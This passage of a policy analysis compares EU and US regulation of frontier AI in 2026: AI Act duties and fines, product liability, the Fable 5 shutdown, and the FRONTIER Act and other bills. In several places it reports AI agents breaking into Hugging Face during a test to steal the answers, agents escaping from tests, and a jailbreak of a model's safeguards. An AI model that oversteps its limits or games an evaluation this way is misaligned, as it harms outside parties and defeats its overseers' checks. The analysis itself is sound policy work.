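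The Act is less clear about when the duties begin. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. OpenAI had not released one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, so it might argue that the Act did not yet cover that model. The Commission could reply that an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in real-world conditions.

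A "serious incident" under the Act includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so it is much wider than California's. It may still leave out an intrusion in which agents steal test answers but do little damage.

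### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is too vague to guide an engineer, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the developers subject to Article 55.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory preparing to release a model first writes a safety framework that defines, among other things, how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the model's systemic risks and must consider at least these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model for these risks and normally has qualified outsiders test it too, but it may skip outside testing if, for example, the model is similar to one already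 shown to be safe.

The signatory then compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or not go ahead. Finally, it sends the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report explaining the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release.

The developer still chooses its own limits and judges whether the model is within them, but the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge a limit that is too lenient. The public and rival developers may not see enough to do the same.

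Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. Until official standards exist, a signatory can point to the Code, whereas any other developer must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law, but it must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

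Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta is still bound by Article 55, but it has more room to argue about what the article requires. For instance, Article 55 does not mention outside testers, so a developer that hasn't signed could claim that its own staff test just as well, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was adequate.

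### Fines that grow with the company

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, or 15 million euros if that is more. It must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

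For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation. If the firm saved $10 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, the maximum would deter it even if the chance of punishment were only 1 in 150. The Commission might well impose less, but a fine of a tenth of the maximum, imposed for one breach in ten, would still cost the firm $15 million on average, which is more than it saved. The $250 million needed to deter a firm that also gains from an earlier release is a sixth of the maximum.

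The formula is harsher on a small developer. For a company with 20 million euros in revenue, three per cent is 600,000 euros, so the 15-million-euro limit applies and the company could lose three-quarters of a year's revenue. For breaches of the high-risk rules, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so the same company would owe at most 600,000 euros. The difference is defensible, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, but Parliament and governments also did not extend the lower limit to start-ups whose models pose no systemic risk.

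### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish developers who ignored them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes how the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

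On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the source code. It can also require safeguards, restrict a model, or order a developer to withdraw or recall it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One dealt with security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

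On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

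No formal case or fine under these rules was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act, because four months is a short time for a regulator that must hear a company's defence before fining it. Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission can put detailed questions to developers and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers.

### Damages without proof of fault

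The AI Act does not provide for compensation, so an injured person has to rely on other laws, chiefly the product liability directive, which replaces one from 1985. The new directive makes the manufacturer strictly liable, so the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

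The directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable.

Victims can claim for death, physical injury and damage to property. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), they can also claim for medically recognised psychological harm and for the loss of data not used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive removes the old financial caps and the 500-euro minimum for property damage. Both users and bystanders can sue, and a manufacturer remains liable even if a hacker exploited a flaw in its product.

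However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for business. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves either. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July attack because it is a company. A family whose child had been harmed by a chatbot could try to claim, as could someone injured when an AI system shut down a hospital's equipment.

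The manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can restrict this defence under certain conditions. The defence matters a good deal for AI because some of the worst dangers may be undiscovered. A developer will find it harder to blame a later change, since it remains responsible for defects caused by its own software updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

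### When the maker holds the evidence

A person harmed by AI usually knows much less about the system than its developer does. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the developer can still try to prove otherwise (Cutajar, 2026, *Defective By Design*).

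Suppose a family's claim is worth 1 million euros and only the defect is in dispute. The family has a 60 per cent chance of proving it with the developer's test records and a 20 per cent chance without them. Without the presumption, hiding the records would save the developer an average of 400,000 euros. With the presumption, hiding them might raise the family's chance to 90 per cent and cost the developer an extra 300,000 euros on average, so the developer would do better to hand them over.

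Courts can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This would help families like those in the chatbot lawsuits, who often cannot trace how a model produced a particular answer. It would not help them if the harm would probably have happened even with a filter.

The strongest connection with the AI Act is another presumption, under which the court presumes that a product was defective if it breaks a compulsory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The high-risk rules fit this description well, so postponing them also postpones part of the help for victims. Article 55 is less certain to qualify because it applies to models and to EU-wide risks.

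The two laws can also deter together where neither would alone. Suppose the imaginary developer, worth $5 billion, has $1 billion in yearly revenue and faces a maximum fine of $30 million. If individuals could claim at least $5 billion after an accident, its $10 million safeguard would avoid $5 million a year in expected damages. Without liability, the developer would buy the safeguard only if the chance of that fine were above one in three, but with liability a chance above one in six is enough. If individuals could claim only $2 billion, the safeguard would avoid $2 million in expected damages, and the chance would have to be above 27 per cent.

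All this depends on national law, because a directive obliges governments to change their laws. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, and about a third of countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had still not published a draft. Products that went on sale before 9 December stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

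### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI liability directive. It covered fault-based claims, including those against a business that used an AI system badly, and would have helped people claim for losses that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

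The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers, and it formally did so later that year. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) links the withdrawal to European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. It describes a reversal in policy, since the European Parliament started in 2017 with the shortcomings of liability law, but the EU ended up relying mainly on rules that apply before harm occurs.

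Supporters of withdrawal argued that the AI Act and the product liability directive already covered much of the same ground, and that a third law would add to the cost of compliance. But the victims it would have helped now depend on 27 national systems of fault-based liability. A rejected job applicant who sues for fault has to prove what the company did wrong, with no special right to see how its software works. The AI Act will give some people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but an explanation is only a first step towards compensation.

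### Too heavy, or too light

Smaller firms object that the high-risk rules demand paperwork that only large companies can easily afford. In 2026 the EU accepted much of this objection and conceded that the burden had been heavier than expected. It postponed the duties, gave all small and medium-sized firms a simpler way to document their quality systems, and extended the lower fines to somewhat larger companies. Most small firms also never train a model near the 10^25 threshold, so Article 55 does not apply to them directly. They may benefit from it, because they build products on models that other companies have had to test.

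The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised the Commission for doing too little. Soares quotes its complaint that Europe had answered the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". Others who want a stricter law point out that makers assess most sensitive uses themselves and that frontier developers decide when their own models are safe enough. One reason to doubt the companies' own assessments is Virkkunen's warning, reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, that competition may push them to release products they have not tested sufficiently.

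The Commission responds that it does not have to take a developer's word. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. For high-risk uses, it can extend outside assessment to the categories that makers now assess alone, if there are enough notified bodies. Neither power helps until the Commission uses it, and it might not, partly because of the shortage of inspectors.

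Staffing is the more pressing problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's airliners had 45 and still missed the redesign of MCAS. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the 2026 amendments call for adequate permanent staff with technical expertise. Outside scientists can help design tests, but the office's own staff have to read the reports and notice what a developer has left out.

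Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for an office of that size, but it would mean confronting mostly American companies. When the Commission announced an 890-million-euro fine on Google under a different law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine under the AI Act could be larger, and the Commission has to consider that threat when deciding whether to impose one.

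## Washington: government testing before release

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 President Donald Trump set up a system that lets the government examine the most capable models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Several bills in Congress would replace this improvised system with powers and limits set in law.

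### A voluntary review

Trump put off signing a similar order on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered" based on a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

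The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to the legal site Just Security, the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the danger. The criteria are narrow, since they might not cover a model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking. Voluntary review also puts careful developers at a disadvantage because rivals that skip it can release first, whereas a compulsory review would delay them all.

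### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

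The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

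On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

OpenAI then limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, offering it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The administration permitted a general launch on 8 July.

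### Why critics call this licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity until an official allows it. In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government had created such a system for AI. He later described the new arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in *Lawfare*, a legal publication. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

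Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, largely confirmed the last point in July. When a member of Congress asked how officials could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026).

A developer planning a release could not have worked out in advance how to stay on the right side of this system:

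- **Criteria.** The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the letter to Anthropic did not explain what level of danger had justified it. In August the White House agreed a fuller framework with leading companies but, as Forlini (2026) reported, did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) found that smaller AI labs, which had less part in the talks, were unhappy about this.
- **Deadlines.** The order limits the early-access period to 30 days but sets no date by which officials must object or approve. Anthropic waited 19 days and OpenAI 12.
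- **Appeal.** The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and the terms for restoring Fable 5 came out of private negotiations.

Testing before release did not protect Anthropic either. For weeks before the launch, it worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. They found no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic had said publicly that narrower ones would probably exist.

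The existence of a jailbreak is not, by itself, a good reason to withdraw a model. If testers try 1,000 varied ways round a safeguard and all of them fail, the rule of three implies that the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, hostile users who made 100,000 attempts might succeed 300 times. Almost any model would fail a test that allowed no successes. A better criterion would be how much harm a successful jailbreak makes possible beyond what other available models already allow, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about this.

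An unpredictable shutdown is also a strange deterrent. If Fable 5 had been earning $10 million a day, 19 days offline would have cost $190 million, far more than any state fine for breaking a safety framework. But a developer that cannot tell what triggers the penalty doesn't know which safeguard would avoid it, and may sensibly spend the money on good relations with officials instead. Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same secret powers to favour a friendly company or hold back a critic.

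### The government's case

The administration defends the decision as a quick response to a real concern. Kessler told Congress that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. His bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Unlike a licence application, such a letter does not need sign-off from other departments. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as a "last resort".

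Some of this is persuasive, since a security service may know things about would-be attackers that it cannot reveal, and a published threshold would tell developers how to train a model that falls just short of it. Supporters add that early access benefits the public. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points out that companies such as OpenAI already gave defenders early access to their hacking models, and that the order makes this standard procedure.

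An emergency might justify a 90-minute deadline on the first evening, but the government then had 19 days to publish at least an outline of its reasons. Kessler also told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although both parties were complaining that there were too few rules to follow.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But a chatbot's answer to a foreign customer does not exist until the customer asks for it, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Kessler's bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. In 2025, the administration had also scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list.

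### A pledge to self-police

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls worked, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

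NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Those features determined whether pollution audits in Gujarat were honest. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Elon Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own.

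Developers do sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because it had fallen short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. But a pledge adds something only when keeping it would hurt the developer and a rival is about to release, and the accord then gives the developer no reason to keep it except to avoid embarrassment.

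### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed of the bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It takes much from the California and Illinois laws but goes further for the biggest companies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
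|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

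Counting what a company spends improves on California's revenue test, because a start-up with small sales and a billion-dollar training budget escapes California's main duties but not the federal ones. However, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Tech Policy Press argues that computing power is a useful first screen because it is easy to measure beforehand, but that regulators should also test for dangerous abilities and have the authority to update the criteria.

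Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, which California and Illinois do not have. Government-licensed private verifiers would judge both whether a framework was good enough and whether the company had followed it. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

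The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, though two provisions partly offset this. The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that had approved an inadequately protected model. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of their licence as almost the only penalty they face.

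### What counts as safe enough

The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A system could pass the FRONTIER Act's test without a safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose the imaginary developer's system is worth $100 million a year to society and, without the $10 million safeguard, its expected harm is $40 million a year. It would pass, but the safeguard would prevent $20 million of harm for half that cost, so the Hand formula would require it.

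The test works better on systems that should not exist. If the system were worth only $15 million a year, it would fail the test even with the safeguard, because $20 million of expected harm would remain. Negligence law would let that business continue.

A breach would cost up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation, so a developer that went a year without a safeguard promised in its framework could be fined up to $365 million. That would deter a calculating firm if the chance of paying were above about 1 in 36. In California, where the law does not make each day a separate violation, the same broken promise might cost $1 million. The federal bill's daily fines apply to breaking the framework and to obstructing the verifier. The bill itself sets no fine for ignoring a verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

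### Who can stop a model, and what they must prove

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, development or use inside the company on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require approval before release. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

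In court the burden would shift to the developer, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a final order was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order on its merits until a final one followed, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A shutdown as long as Anthropic's could therefore begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The company would still be much better off than it was in June, because it would get a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

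The delay before a court can step in may be open to constitutional challenge. If American courts decide that the constitution protects a model's output as speech, any licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and quick access to a judge, and the government would bear the burden of proof.

The bill's requirement that a risk be "imminent" is also looser than one might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A present risk can therefore qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. A Secretary could argue that a 2-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $20 billion accident already qualifies, though a court would have to agree that the chance was material.

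Defying an emergency order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. The fine alone might not deter a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, since a model that brought in a fifth of that would earn about $27 million a day. The bill adds court injunctions and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which executives cannot treat as a business expense.

Emergency orders would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction is aimed at episodes like the one in June, but an administration could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign rivals.

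### Deadlines, kill switches and a gap for tests

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA test AI models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. American drug law had a similar default until Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. The default is easier to justify for AI than for drugs, because a leading model may earn money for only a year and a review with no end date would in effect ban it. Even so, a 60-day review would take up a sixth of that year, and an overworked agency would let models through because it had run out of time.

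The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) relies on shutdown orders. Its fines are $2 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. But it excludes incidents that happen inside structured testing, and the July intrusion into Hugging Face began during such a test. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking the test, since they broke in to steal the answers. The government could reply that a test ends when a model enters somebody else's computers, and lawmakers could settle the question by writing that rule into the exclusion. Developers do need freedom to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment without treating each instance as an emergency.

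The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem. It requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured or it happens during a test. It excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit. The Act would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the July attack within 72 hours of learning of it.

### When the regulated write the rules

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that imminently threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. The department would have to make its case before the judge decided. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's call, on the day of the shutdown, for a power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

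It would also have suited Anthropic well in June. By the company's account, the government had evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, and no judge would have found that to be an imminent threat to 50 lives. If the account was wrong, the government would have had to show why to someone independent, which is a strong point in the draft's favour. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the extra step need not be slow.

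The threshold is more concerning because it would require the threat to be imminent, though its numbers match those in the California legislature's definition of a catastrophe. The imaginary developer's 2-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster would almost never count as imminent, and neither would most low-probability hazards until it was too late. A court-ordered block is a reasonable emergency measure, but it doesn't replace routine duties to test and install safeguards.

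Companies know best what a test can reveal and what a safeguard costs, so legislators should read their drafts. But a firm may propose rules that it already meets and its rivals don't, or a power so hard to use that nobody will use it. Legislators can check for both problems by applying the draft to a real case. Anthropic's draft probably would not have stopped Anthropic's own models in June or OpenAI's agents in July, whose attack did limited financial damage and was over before OpenAI knew about it.

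### Floor or ceiling

A federal law can let states impose stricter rules, but the FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and publishing information about catastrophic risks. An earlier executive order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws as targets for legal challenge, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

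Those are the areas that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. The federal bill would less clearly block a stricter requirement, such as the shutdown control in California's vetoed bill, because a duty to install a safeguard is not obviously within any of the three areas. States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection, so the suits against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

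The argument for a ceiling is that developers sell the same model everywhere. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on near-identical reports. So far the burden is much lighter, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. Under Obernolte's bill, state attorneys general could receive the reports and sue for the federal penalties.

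The argument for making federal law a minimum that states may exceed is that states notice problems sooner. Illinois required audits before Congress did, and in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department, rather than the federal regulator, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A compromise would let states add duties but require them to accept one federal audit, much as Illinois already accepts equivalent federal rules.

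The bill's limits on state law would take effect as soon as it became law, but developers would then have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If courts read the limits as covering existing state laws, there could be a year with neither state nor federal duties in force. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Unless the current Congress acts first, they will all lapse when a new one takes over in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged in March 2027, the first federal audits would be due to start by March 2028, about two months after those in Illinois. The June order remains in force, and the Commerce Department can still send another letter.
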